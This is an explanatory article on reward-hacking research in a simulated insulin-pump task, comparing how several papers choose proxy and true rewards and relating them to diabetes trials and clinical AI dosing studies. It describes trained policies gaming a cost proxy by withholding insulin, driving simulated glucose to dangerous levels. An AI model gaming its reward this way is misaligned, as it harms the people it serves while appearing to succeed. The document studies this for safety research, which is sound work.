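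Continuous glucose measures share HbA1c's other main defect, which is that they don't capture what drugs do besides changing glucose. Rosiglitazone can cause fluid retention and heart failure even in a patient with perfect sensor readings. Sotagliflozin can cause ketoacidosis when glucose is nearly normal, so a patient could need emergency treatment while every hour still counted as time in range.

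## What do simulated insulin-dosing tests of AI count as the true reward?

AI safety researchers use a simulated insulin pump to study what happens when an AI system optimizes an imperfect measure. The system learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step it observes a situation and takes an action, and a formula called the reward function returns a number. The rule that chooses the action is called the policy. In these experiments the policy is a neural network, which training adjusts to raise the total reward.

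Researchers who run these tests write two reward functions and designate one as the true reward. They train a policy on the other, the proxy, and score it on the true reward. They call it reward hacking when a policy does well on the proxy and badly on the true reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this in four simulated settings: insulin dosing, traffic control, pandemic restrictions and an Atari game. Later researchers kept the simulated patient but swapped the two rewards, so the original proxy became the true reward.

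### A virtual patient

The simulated patient has type 1 diabetes, eats meals and wears a continuous glucose monitor with noisy readings. Every five minutes, the policy receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses (96 numbers) and chooses the next dose. This data doesn't include meals, so the policy can react to one only once glucose starts to rise. Insulin also takes time to act, so a dose that suits the current reading can cause hypoglycemia two hours later.

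The simulated patient is based on the UVA/Padova simulator, a set of equations for how meals, insulin and the liver change blood glucose, which Fox and colleagues (2020) adapted for reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues call the simulator FDA-approved without saying what it was approved for. In 2008, the FDA accepted an earlier version as a substitute for animal tests of insulin controllers, so that developers could go from simulation to trials in people. That decision concerned how realistically simulated glucose responds to insulin over hours and days. The FDA did not accept the simulator as a way to predict blindness, heart attacks or deaths, which it does not simulate.

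### The risk formula

Fox and colleagues trained their policies on a glycemic risk formula that Magni and colleagues had published in 2007. For a glucose level G in mg/dL,

penalty = 10 × (3.5506 × ((ln G)^0.8353 − 3.7932))²

The reward is the negative of the penalty. The logarithm stretches the low end of the glucose scale, where a difference of 20 mg/dL matters much more than at the high end. Squaring makes the penalty rise in either direction from the glucose level where it is lowest.

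The constants pass a simple check. They put the minimum penalty at 139 mg/dL and give the same penalty, 25.0, at 70 and 280 mg/dL. A mistyped digit would probably have broken that match. The brackets matter because if 3.5506 multiplied only the logarithm term, before the subtraction, the minimum would fall at about 3 mg/dL, a level nobody could survive.

Pan and colleagues don't print a formula, but they cite an older risk measure from Kovatchev and colleagues (2000), which has the same form with different constants:

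penalty = 10 × (1.509 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381))²

The table compares the two.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Magni penalty | Kovatchev penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| 70 | 25.0 | 7.8 |
| 140 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| 180 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| 300 | 30.1 | 34.0 |

An hour at 50 mg/dL is almost twice as bad as an hour at 300 mg/dL under Magni's formula, but about a third less bad under Kovatchev's. A policy that replaced some hours of high glucose with hours of low glucose could therefore improve one score and worsen the other. The glucose level with the lowest risk score also differs between the formulas. A patient whose glucose stayed at that level would have an HbA1c of about 6.5% under Magni's formula and 5.5% under Kovatchev's, using the standard conversion.

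Both formulas describe a patient's glucose better than HbA1c does. Patients A and B from the first section both have an HbA1c of 7.0%, but Patient B spends three hours a day at 50 mg/dL. Magni's formula gives Patient A an average penalty of 1.3 and Patient B 12.8. It also distinguishes Patients C and D, who have the same HbA1c and time in range. Patient C's average penalty is 1.6, while Patient D, who spends an hour at 52 mg/dL, has an average penalty of 4.8.

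### Cost as the true reward

Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes to minimize glycemic risk. They then scored the networks for a patient with little money, who may prefer the treatment with the lowest expected cost to the one with the lowest risk. They cite research on Americans who ration insulin because of its price. For such a patient, they defined the true reward as the expected cost of hospital visits plus the cost of insulin, with lower costs scoring better.

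Larger networks reduced glycemic risk more than smaller ones did, but they also gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit for hypoglycemia at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the larger network's treatment cost more overall. They counted this as a case in which optimizing the proxy reduced the true reward, even though the patient's measured health risk had improved.

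At those prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin (1,350 ÷ 0.32), or about three months' supply at 45 units a day. But emergency visits are rare, so insulin still accounts for most of the total cost. At the DCCT's intensive-treatment rate of 61.2 severe episodes of hypoglycemia per 100 patient-years, a patient would have about 0.034 episodes in 20 days. Even if every episode led to an emergency visit, the expected cost of visits over 20 days would be about $45, compared with $288 for insulin at 45 units a day.

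An increase of just over 7 units a day would also cost $45 over 20 days. At the DCCT's rate of severe episodes, a larger increase would cost more than it saved even if it prevented all of them. So it is unsurprising that a network that gave more insulin did worse on cost.

If insulin and emergency visits for hypoglycemia are the only costs counted, the cheapest treatment is no insulin. The patient would avoid both costs but would develop ketoacidosis and die. A more complete account would also include the cost of treating ketoacidosis and, over a longer period, the cost of dialysis and other care for complications.

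A patient who can't afford much insulin presumably also wants to stay alive and well, so a reward for that patient would have to combine health and cost. The larger networks might still have given more insulin than such a patient would choose, but a comparison based on cost alone can't show that.

Pan and colleagues classify the insulin task as an "ontological" error, in which the proxy and the true reward use different quantities to capture the same concept. Their traffic example fits this description because average speed and average commute time both measure congestion. In the insulin task, however, health risk and cost are different goals, and a patient could reasonably care about both. The task would fit better in another of their categories, "misweighting", if the true reward included both goals and the proxy gave cost too little weight.

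### Cost as the proxy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the same simulated patient but reverses the rewards. The proxy rewards spending less on insulin, and the true reward is a standard measure of the patient's health risk. In this version, a policy hacks the reward by saving money in ways that harm the patient's health.

They also proposed a formal definition of reward hacking. It starts from a base policy, which is a reasonable existing way of doing the task. For insulin dosing, the base policy imitates a conventional controller that sets the dose according to how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward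 than the base policy.

The table shows the median true reward from five training runs. The last column divides each score by 5,760, the number of five-minute steps in a run, assuming the score is a plain sum of the penalties.

| Policy | True reward (thousands) | Average penalty per step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the cost proxy | −599.0 | 104 |
| Base policy | −72.6 | 12.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | 7.5 |

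If the penalties come from Magni's formula, a patient whose glucose stayed at about 590 mg/dL would have an average penalty of 104. A person with type 1 diabetes who stayed at that level for days would be in danger of dying from ketoacidosis. The base policy's average is close to Patient B's 12.8, although different highs and lows may have produced it. Even the policy trained directly on the true reward had a higher average penalty than Patient D.

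Training on cost probably failed because it broke the correlation between cost and risk. The conventional controller gives more insulin when glucose is high, so high costs and high risk tend to occur together. A policy trained only to save money can cut costs by withholding insulin, which raises risk.

Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that usually gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy, but the shortfalls add up and leave the patient with glucose far outside the healthy range.

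One common way to prevent the problem is to penalize a policy for choosing different actions from the base policy. On the insulin task, the two versions of this method scored −73.4 and −74.8 thousand, no better than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalized the policy for reaching different combinations of actions and situations, where the situation includes the patient's glucose levels. The best version of their method scored −47.6 thousand, closing most of the gap between the base policy and the policy trained on the true reward.

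The formal definition can't determine which of the two rewards should be the true one. Correlation is symmetric, so if cost correlates with health risk under the base policy, health risk correlates equally well with cost, and either could serve as the proxy. The researchers have to choose the true reward before they apply the definition.

The original experiment also doesn't show whether its larger networks were reward hacking under this definition, because Pan and colleagues compared them with small networks, not with a base policy. A large network's treatment could cost more than a small one's but still less than that of a base policy such as a conventional controller.

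### The reversal in later papers

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) also use cost as the proxy and health risk as the true reward. They describe the proxy as the cost of insulin and hospital visits, which is how the original paper describes its true reward. Their method starts with the flawed proxy and learns a correction from comparisons between pairs of simulated runs.

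The proxy is hard to correct in this task because it penalizes cost, and the treatments that are best for the patient's health cost more. The correction method still did better than the alternatives tested, but the insulin policy's performance eventually declined with further training on the corrected reward. Small errors in the correction may have given the policy new ways to raise its score without helping the patient.

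Researchers were still using the reversed version as of April 2026. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses expected patient cost as the proxy and a quantity called "magni_bg" as the true reward. The name evidently refers to Magni's formula applied to blood glucose.

| Paper | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | glycemic risk | expected cost of insulin and hospital visits |
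| Laidlaw and colleagues | cost of insulin | health risk |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | cost of insulin and hospital visits | health risk |
| Liu and colleagues | expected patient cost | "magni_bg" |

Laidlaw and colleagues credit the 2022 paper with first studying the task as an example of reward hacking, but they don't explain the swap when they describe the task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that they use the same environments and configurations as both earlier papers, except for a change to an unrelated task. That can't be true of the insulin rewards if each paper's description of its own experiment is correct, because the two earlier papers assign those rewards in opposite ways.

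We can only guess at the reason for the change. It may come from a summary table in the 2022 paper, which gives the insulin task's objective as "minimize health risk" and so makes health look like the true reward. But the same row describes the proxy as "risk in place of cost", and cost is clearly the true reward in the main text. Someone who relied on the table's objective alone would arrive at the later version. Or the later researchers may have found health a more sensible true objective than cost.

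The later version is a clearer example of reward hacking. Most people would agree that a policy has failed if it lets a patient's glucose rise to 590 mg/dL to save on insulin, while many would see nothing wrong with a policy that spends more on insulin and controls glucose better. But results from the insulin task can't be combined across papers without checking which reward each paper treats as the true one. A policy that gives more insulin to reduce glycemic risk goes against the true reward in the 2022 paper but follows it in the other three.

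### How the true reward shapes the results

The true reward is meant to represent a goal that nobody can write down, so the training method shouldn't have access to it. But in these experiments, researchers have the formula and use it for more than the final score.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each method at several penalty strengths and reported the strength with the best true reward. In their full results for the most successful method, the insulin policy scored −47.5 thousand at the best strength, −113.3 thousand at five times that strength, and −164.0 thousand at a twentieth of it. The last two scores are worse than the base policy's. Someone without access to the true reward could easily have chosen a strength that harmed the simulated patient.

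Liu and colleagues similarly object that selecting settings by the true reward isn't feasible in practice, when nobody knows it. Their method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of all the possible true rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy. They choose that correlation by the policy's worst-case score, which doesn't require knowing the true reward.

In the experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the true reward is also the source of the feedback. Their method is meant to learn from people who compare two runs and say which they prefer. Asking experts for that many comparisons would have been too expensive, so a program generated the answers from the true reward, with some randomness. This is standard practice in the field and a reasonable way to test whether the method can recover a known objective. But no doctor or patient judged the treatments,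 so the experiments can't show whether their preferences would have matched the true reward.

Liu and colleagues come closest to discussing that problem. One version of their method needs a list of features that the true reward might depend on, and they did not apply it to the insulin task. The original simulator offers several measures related to the patient's health, but Liu and colleagues note that choosing a suitable combination is hard without knowing what clinicians intend. They kept the single formula from earlier work.

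### Twenty days

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the length of a run as 5,760 steps, which is 20 days at five minutes per step. The DCCT followed its patients for an average of 6.5 years, almost 120 times as long.

Twenty days is too short even for HbA1c to respond fully. In the simple model from the first section, the most recent 20 of the 120 days account for about 31% of the result (1 − (100 ÷ 120)²). If a policy changed a patient's average glucose on the first day of a 20-day run, less than a third of the eventual change in HbA1c would appear by the end.

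The policies also learn to plan over a much shorter period than 20 days. In reinforcement learning, a discount rate usually makes later rewards count for less during training. Laidlaw and colleagues set it at 0.99 per step for the insulin task, so a penalty one step later counts 99% as much as an immediate one. A penalty counts half as much after 69 steps, or a little under six hours (0.99^69), and about 6% as much after a day (0.99^288).

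A window of several hours is long enough to cover a meal, the insulin given for it and any hypoglycemia that follows. But a policy trained this way gets almost no reward for accepting a worse afternoon to improve glucose next week. Neither the early worsening of retinopathy nor the later benefit to the eyes can occur in a 20-day run, and the risk formula would not reflect them anyway because it depends only on glucose.

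## What do the diabetes trials imply about that true reward?

The formula for the insulin task's true reward scores only glucose, although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the task's goal as "patient health outcomes" and Laidlaw and colleagues write that the true reward captures patient health. Glucose is a biomarker by the FDA's definitions, so a glucose formula used in place of health is a surrogate, just as HbA1c is. Pan and colleagues used a formula of this kind as their proxy and describe it more narrowly, as reflecting a patient's risk of an acute episode of hypoglycemia.

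The formula also has less evidence behind it than HbA1c. Regulators accept HbA1c as a surrogate for microvascular complications because trials lowered patients' HbA1c and then counted complications. None of the large outcome trials treated patients to a target score on a glycemic risk formula. The FDA does not even accept time in range, which comes from the same sensor readings, as an established surrogate.

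Laidlaw and colleagues ran into a similar problem in another task, where they trained a language model to score well with a small model of human preferences and treated a much larger preference model as the true reward. In the insulin task, they also trained a policy directly on the true reward to see how high it could score. They skipped that step for the language model because they had found that, with enough training, it could hack the larger preference model too. The insulin simulator has no deaths or complications to check the formula against, so a problem like this wouldn't show up there.

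### What the formula leaves out

The trials show that some of the formula's omissions matter. Others are only possible problems for a simulated pump, which gives a single drug.

| Left out | Evidence from trials | For a simulated insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| Death | more deaths in ACCORD despite lower HbA1c; far fewer in EMPA-REG than its fall in HbA1c predicted | shown to matter when drugs differ, uncertain for insulin alone |
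| Complications that take years | less retinopathy in the DCCT, after more worsening in the first year | shown to matter |
| Weight | about 3 kg more gained with intensive treatment in ACCORD | gain likely, serious harm only possible |
| Ketoacidosis | 3.0% with sotagliflozin and 0.6% with placebo, despite lower HbA1c | shown for that drug, possible for a pump |
| Treatment burden | regulators disagreed on whether fewer injections of icodec justified more hypoglycemia | matters to decisions, probably less with a pump |
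| The patient's priorities | trials measure outcomes but can't decide their relative value | differ between patients |

Most of the evidence on death comes from comparisons of drugs or combinations of drugs. But a simulated pump's policy controls only the dose and timing of insulin, so it can't choose a drug that lowers glucose but damages the heart. ACCORD's excess deaths may still be relevant, because the intensive group also used more insulin, but nobody knows what caused those deaths.

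For the eyes and kidneys, the formula probably gives the better treatment a higher score in the long run, even though it doesn't measure the outcome. Early worsening of retinopathy is an exception, because a policy that normalized glucose quickly would score better from the first day while the patient's eyes might get worse.

Ketoacidosis in a pump user usually comes with high glucose, which the formula penalizes. But the formula scores each reading separately and adds the scores. A patient who spends 20 hours in a row at 400 mg/dL gets the same penalty as one who spends an hour there on each of 20 days, although the first is in much more danger of ketoacidosis.

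A trial can measure weight gain and treatment burden, but not how much they should count. A formula with fixed constants sets their importance in advance and makes it the same for every patient.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give an intuitive rule for when a proxy can safely leave things out. Everything it omits must matter less, taken together, than any single thing it includes. In their example, a person wants a robot to clean three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for two of them is safe, because no plan that scores higher on those two can be worse overall. Rewarding it only for the attic isn't safe, because cleaning just the attic would score higher than cleaning both of the other rooms. The glucose formula breaks this rule because it leaves out death, which matters more than the difference it counts between 178 and 180 mg/dL.

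### The case for the formula

The formula has a clear advantage over HbA1c as a reward because it penalizes low glucose. A policy trained only to lower HbA1c could do so by causing hypoglycemia.

Rare severe lows still count for very little. Magni's formula gives each reading at 30 mg/dL a penalty of 129, and an hour at that level could easily leave a person unconscious. Suppose a patient has one such hour in 20 days and otherwise stays at 180 mg/dL. The hour raises the average penalty by about 0.26. Keeping glucose at 178 instead of 180 for the rest of the 20 days would lower the average by more than that.

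This weighting would barely count severe hypoglycemia, the main harm of intensive treatment in the DCCT. Intensive treatment caused about 42 extra severe episodes per 100 patient-years. If each one meant an hour at 30 mg/dL, together they would add only about 0.006 to the average penalty. Lowering a steady glucose from 214 to 157 mg/dL, the averages that correspond to the two groups' HbA1c, would reduce the penalty by about 9. The true comparison would be closer, because real glucose isn't steady and mild lows are much more common than severe ones.

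ACCORD is weak evidence against the formula, because its participants were older people with type 2 diabetes who often took several drugs. The simulated patient is more like the DCCT's participants, who had type 1 diabetes. Lower HbA1c accounted for nearly all of the benefit they got from intensive treatment. A policy that safely lowered such patients' glucose for years would probably protect their eyes and kidneys.

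The DCCT's intensive group averaged an HbA1c of 7.1%, while the glucose level that Magni's formula scores as ideal corresponds to about 6.5%. The trial did not test whether lowering HbA1c from 7.1% to 6.5% is worth the added risk of hypoglycemia.

AI researchers also have a defense that doesn't depend on medicine. An experiment on reward hacking needs only two rewards that agree under ordinary behavior and diverge when a policy optimizes one of them. Laidlaw and colleagues' main theorem, for example, guarantees a minimum gain in the true reward:

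gain in true reward ≥ (1 ÷ r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × D))

Here r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and D measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions has moved from the base policy's. Both gains are in standard deviations. With r = 0.6 and D = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.17 ((0.9 − 0.8) ÷ 0.6), but a proxy gain of 0.5 doesn't guarantee any true gain.

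The proof works for any two rewards with the stated correlation, even if neither is related to health. The same is true of the experiments that compare training methods. "Evaluation reward" would be a more accurate name than "true reward", and the change would not affect any scores.

### ACCORD as a case of reward hacking

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition can also be applied to the ACCORD trial, with standard treatment as the base policy, lower HbA1c as the proxy, and survival as the true objective. Much of the definition fits. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that people design a proxy by imagining ordinary behavior and choosing something that tracks their goal under that behavior. Doctors came to trust HbA1c partly because UKPDS patients with lower values had lower death rates. In ACCORD, the intensive-treatment group then reached lower HbA1c than the standard-treatment group but had a 22%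 higher death rate.

Whether ACCORD shows reward hacking depends on the choice of true reward. If the true reward were avoiding nonfatal heart attacks or retinopathy, intensive treatment would have improved it. The result is also much less certain than in the simulation, where the policy trained on cost did far worse than the base policy and its score barely varied between five training runs. ACCORD ran once, and its confidence interval for deaths only narrowly excluded no effect. ADVANCE and VADT found no clear increase in deaths, so they don't show reward hacking under this definition, which requires the true reward to get worse.

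The trials match the required correlation less closely. In the simulation, the two rewards are correlated across the situations and actions of a single policy, while the UKPDS gradient compares different patients. The gradient would qualify if the "situation" included a patient's age and illnesses, since the definition doesn't require the proxy to cause the outcome. But the correlation has to hold under the base policy, and ACCORD's standard group showed no clear relationship between HbA1c and deaths.

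Even a real correlation between HbA1c and death would be tiny, because few people die in any one year. With a death rate of 1.1% a year, the UKPDS gradient, and a standard deviation of one percentage point in HbA1c, the correlation is about 0.016. For the theorem to guarantee any benefit, the proxy would have to gain more than 99.98% of the largest amount possible for a given D. Almost no real treatment could meet that condition, so the theorem rarely guarantees a benefit when the true objective is a rare event.

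ACCORD also didn't find the best possible policy for the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy hackable if a policy that is optimal for it does worse than the base policy. If the proxy always rewards lower HbA1c, no trial is needed to show that it is hackable, because a large enough insulin overdose would lower glucose until the patient died. ACCORD is more informative because its doctors followed a strategy that many experts considered sensible. Most of their patients never reached the target, but a policy optimized imperfectly for the proxy can still count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

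ACCORD differs most from typical reward hacking in which patients died. In typical reward hacking, the same behavior produces both the high proxy score and the bad result. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic task, for example, cars block a highway on-ramp, which raises average speed but leaves the drivers behind them stuck. In ACCORD's intensive group, however, the patients with the lowest HbA1c survived best, and the excess deaths occurred among those whose average HbA1c stayed above 7%. The intensive strategy may have harmed patients in whom it failed to lower HbA1c. The definition can't distinguish this from ordinary reward hacking because it uses only the average result of each policy.

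The correlation between HbA1c and survival was stronger under intensive treatment than in the standard group. In their simulations, Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true rewards over 30 runs of each policy, and in most tasks it was weaker after training but still clearly positive. A persistent correlation is therefore poor evidence that a proxy is safe to optimize, as the surrogate paradox also shows.

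In the simulation, nearly normal doses led to very unusual glucose levels, whereas ACCORD patients needed an unusual amount of treatment to reach an HbA1c that many patients reach safely. This difference matters for the choice of safeguard. Laidlaw and colleagues tested one penalty that compares only the situations a policy reaches and another that also compares its actions. Their theorem covers the first penalty only if the rewards don't depend on the actions. Survival can depend directly on the drugs, so a safeguard that monitored only HbA1c could have missed the danger.

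The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trials, in which drugs reduced premature heartbeats but raised mortality, are a better clinical example of reward hacking than ACCORD.

### A stricter definition

Skalse and colleagues define hackability without a base policy. They call two rewards hackable if one policy can be better than another on the first reward but worse on the second. Across all possible policies, including those that choose actions at random, almost every pair of rewards is hackable. The only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies the same way and pairs in which one reward is the same for every policy.

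By this standard, HbA1c and the avoidance of severe hypoglycemia are clearly a hackable pair, since the DCCT's intensive group had lower HbA1c but much more severe hypoglycemia. HbA1c and survival are also a hackable pair if ACCORD's excess deaths were real. The definition doesn't depend on which patients died or whether either treatment was optimal. It is symmetric, so it doesn't identify which reward is the true one.

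Skalse and colleagues' results are less discouraging for a limited set of policies, where useful unhackable pairs of proxy and true reward can exist. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues apply the definition to a trained policy and a reference policy, much like a trial with two groups. In the DCCT, HbA1c and long-term retinopathy ranked the two treatments the same way, so HbA1c is an unhackable proxy for retinopathy across those two treatments. A new drug or a lower target adds another policy to the set, and the DCCT result doesn't guarantee that the two measures will still agree. It is useful to think of a surrogate's validation in the same way, as evidence that covers the treatments researchers have tested and others that work similarly.

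### Dosing systems tried in patients

Researchers have begun to test AI dosing systems on real patients, and this work also optimizes and measures mainly glucose. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used the hospital records of 12,981 people. The researchers built a model that predicts a patient's glucose, then trained a dosing policy on the model instead of on patients. The policy earned rewards based on glucose and also learned to imitate clinicians' doses, which was meant to keep it within safe limits. The model's glucose predictions were off by an average of 38 mg/dL in the main test, so the policy was trained on a fairly rough approximation of a patient.

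Wang and colleagues then compared the system's doses with those of an expert panel. The average difference was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors. This comparison measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about the best dose. In the records, patients whose actual doses were close to the system's recommendations had better glucose control. That may be because patients with straightforward diabetes respond well to standard doses, which the system had learned to recommend.

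The system's first clinical trial had 16 hospital patients and no comparison group. Average daily fingerstick glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL, and no one had severe hypoglycemia. Glucose often improves in hospital anyway, because staff supervise meals and adjust insulin daily, so the trial can't show how much of the fall was due to the system. Wang and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept. They also call the share of readings in the target range the "patient outcome", although it is a biomarker.

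A later trial at the same Shanghai hospital and two others, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to insulin doses from an AI system or from senior doctors for five days. Time in range averaged 76.4% with the system and 73.6% with the doctors. The difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0), which met the trial's requirement that the system be no more than 6 points worse. Doctors reviewed every recommendation and accepted 98.9% of them, so the trial tested the system under supervision.

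The trial lasted five days, which is long enough to compare glucose but not much else. In the simple red-cell model, the last five days account for only about 8% of an HbA1c result. No one in either group had severe hypoglycemia, but 75 patients treated for five days amount to about one patient-year. At the rate in ACCORD's intensive group, one would expect 0.03 episodes that needed medical help in that time. The trial is good evidence that the system can control glucose in hospital as well as experienced doctors, but it tells us almost nothing about rare harms.

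*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes GLUCOSE, a system trained on the records of 5,228 patients. Its developers estimated from records that its doses would have earned a reward of 0.0 in the main test, compared with −1.29 for the clinicians' doses. The system did not treat those patients. Tight glucose control in intensive care reduced deaths in the 2001 Leuven trial but increased them in NICE-SUGAR, and a higher estimated reward can't show whether a new system would reduce or increase deaths.

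Reinforcement learning for type 1 diabetes, the condition in the simulator, is at an earlier stage. The July 2026 review *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes one such system for insulin pumps that researchers tested on virtual patients. In *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026) set out to develop another from sensor data. Other methods have reached randomized trials. In *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses*, Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues (2025) tested automated dosing advice in adults with type 1 diabetes who inject insulin several times a day.

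A reward can include more than glucose. *Optimizing Health Coaching for Patients With Type 2 Diabetes Using Machine Learning* describes a policy that chooses coaching sessions to improve a combination of HbA1c and quality of life. Its developers fitted it to data from 177 patients, but the coach's actual choice matched its recommendation for only 31 of them at the first stage and 25 at the second, so any estimate of its benefit depends on very few people. In the REINFORCE trial, reinforcement learning selected text messages encouraging patients to take their medicine, and electronic pill bottles recorded whether they did. The trial's report, *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, calls for tests on long-term clinical outcomes.

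### Which claims need patient outcomes?

The simulated insulin task can show that training on one plausible reward makes another much worse, or that one safeguard works better than another in that task. Laidlaw and colleagues found, for example, that it helps to compare situations as well as actions. That finding doesn't depend on whether the glucose formula measures health.

The task can't show how often reward hacking would occur in medicine. Pan and colleagues designed all nine of their proxies to be flawed, and five led to a lower true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues chose some training settings so that reward hacking would occur without a safeguard. Both choices make sense for testing safeguards, but not for estimating how often real proxies fail.

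| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Optimizing one reward can worsen another | simulation |
| One safeguard beats another on this task | simulation with repeated training runs |
| A dosing policy controls glucose in people | a randomized trial with glucose measurements |
| A policy is safe from severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis | counts of these events in enough patients |
| A policy protects sight, kidneys or life | patient outcomes, or a surrogate validated for that outcome with similar treatments |
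| The formula weighs benefits and harms correctly | patients' own judgments as well as outcomes |

A safeguard that works in the simulation might also miss harms as small as those in clinical trials. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method learns from comparisons between pairs of runs. Suppose someone applied it to ACCORD by repeatedly picking one patient from each group and preferring the one who survived. In about 91% of pairs, both patients would have survived or both would have died, so neither would be preferred. In 56% of the remaining pairs, the patient who died would have been the one on intensive treatment. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require roughly 6,000 pairs, but ACCORD's two groups could supply only about 5,100.
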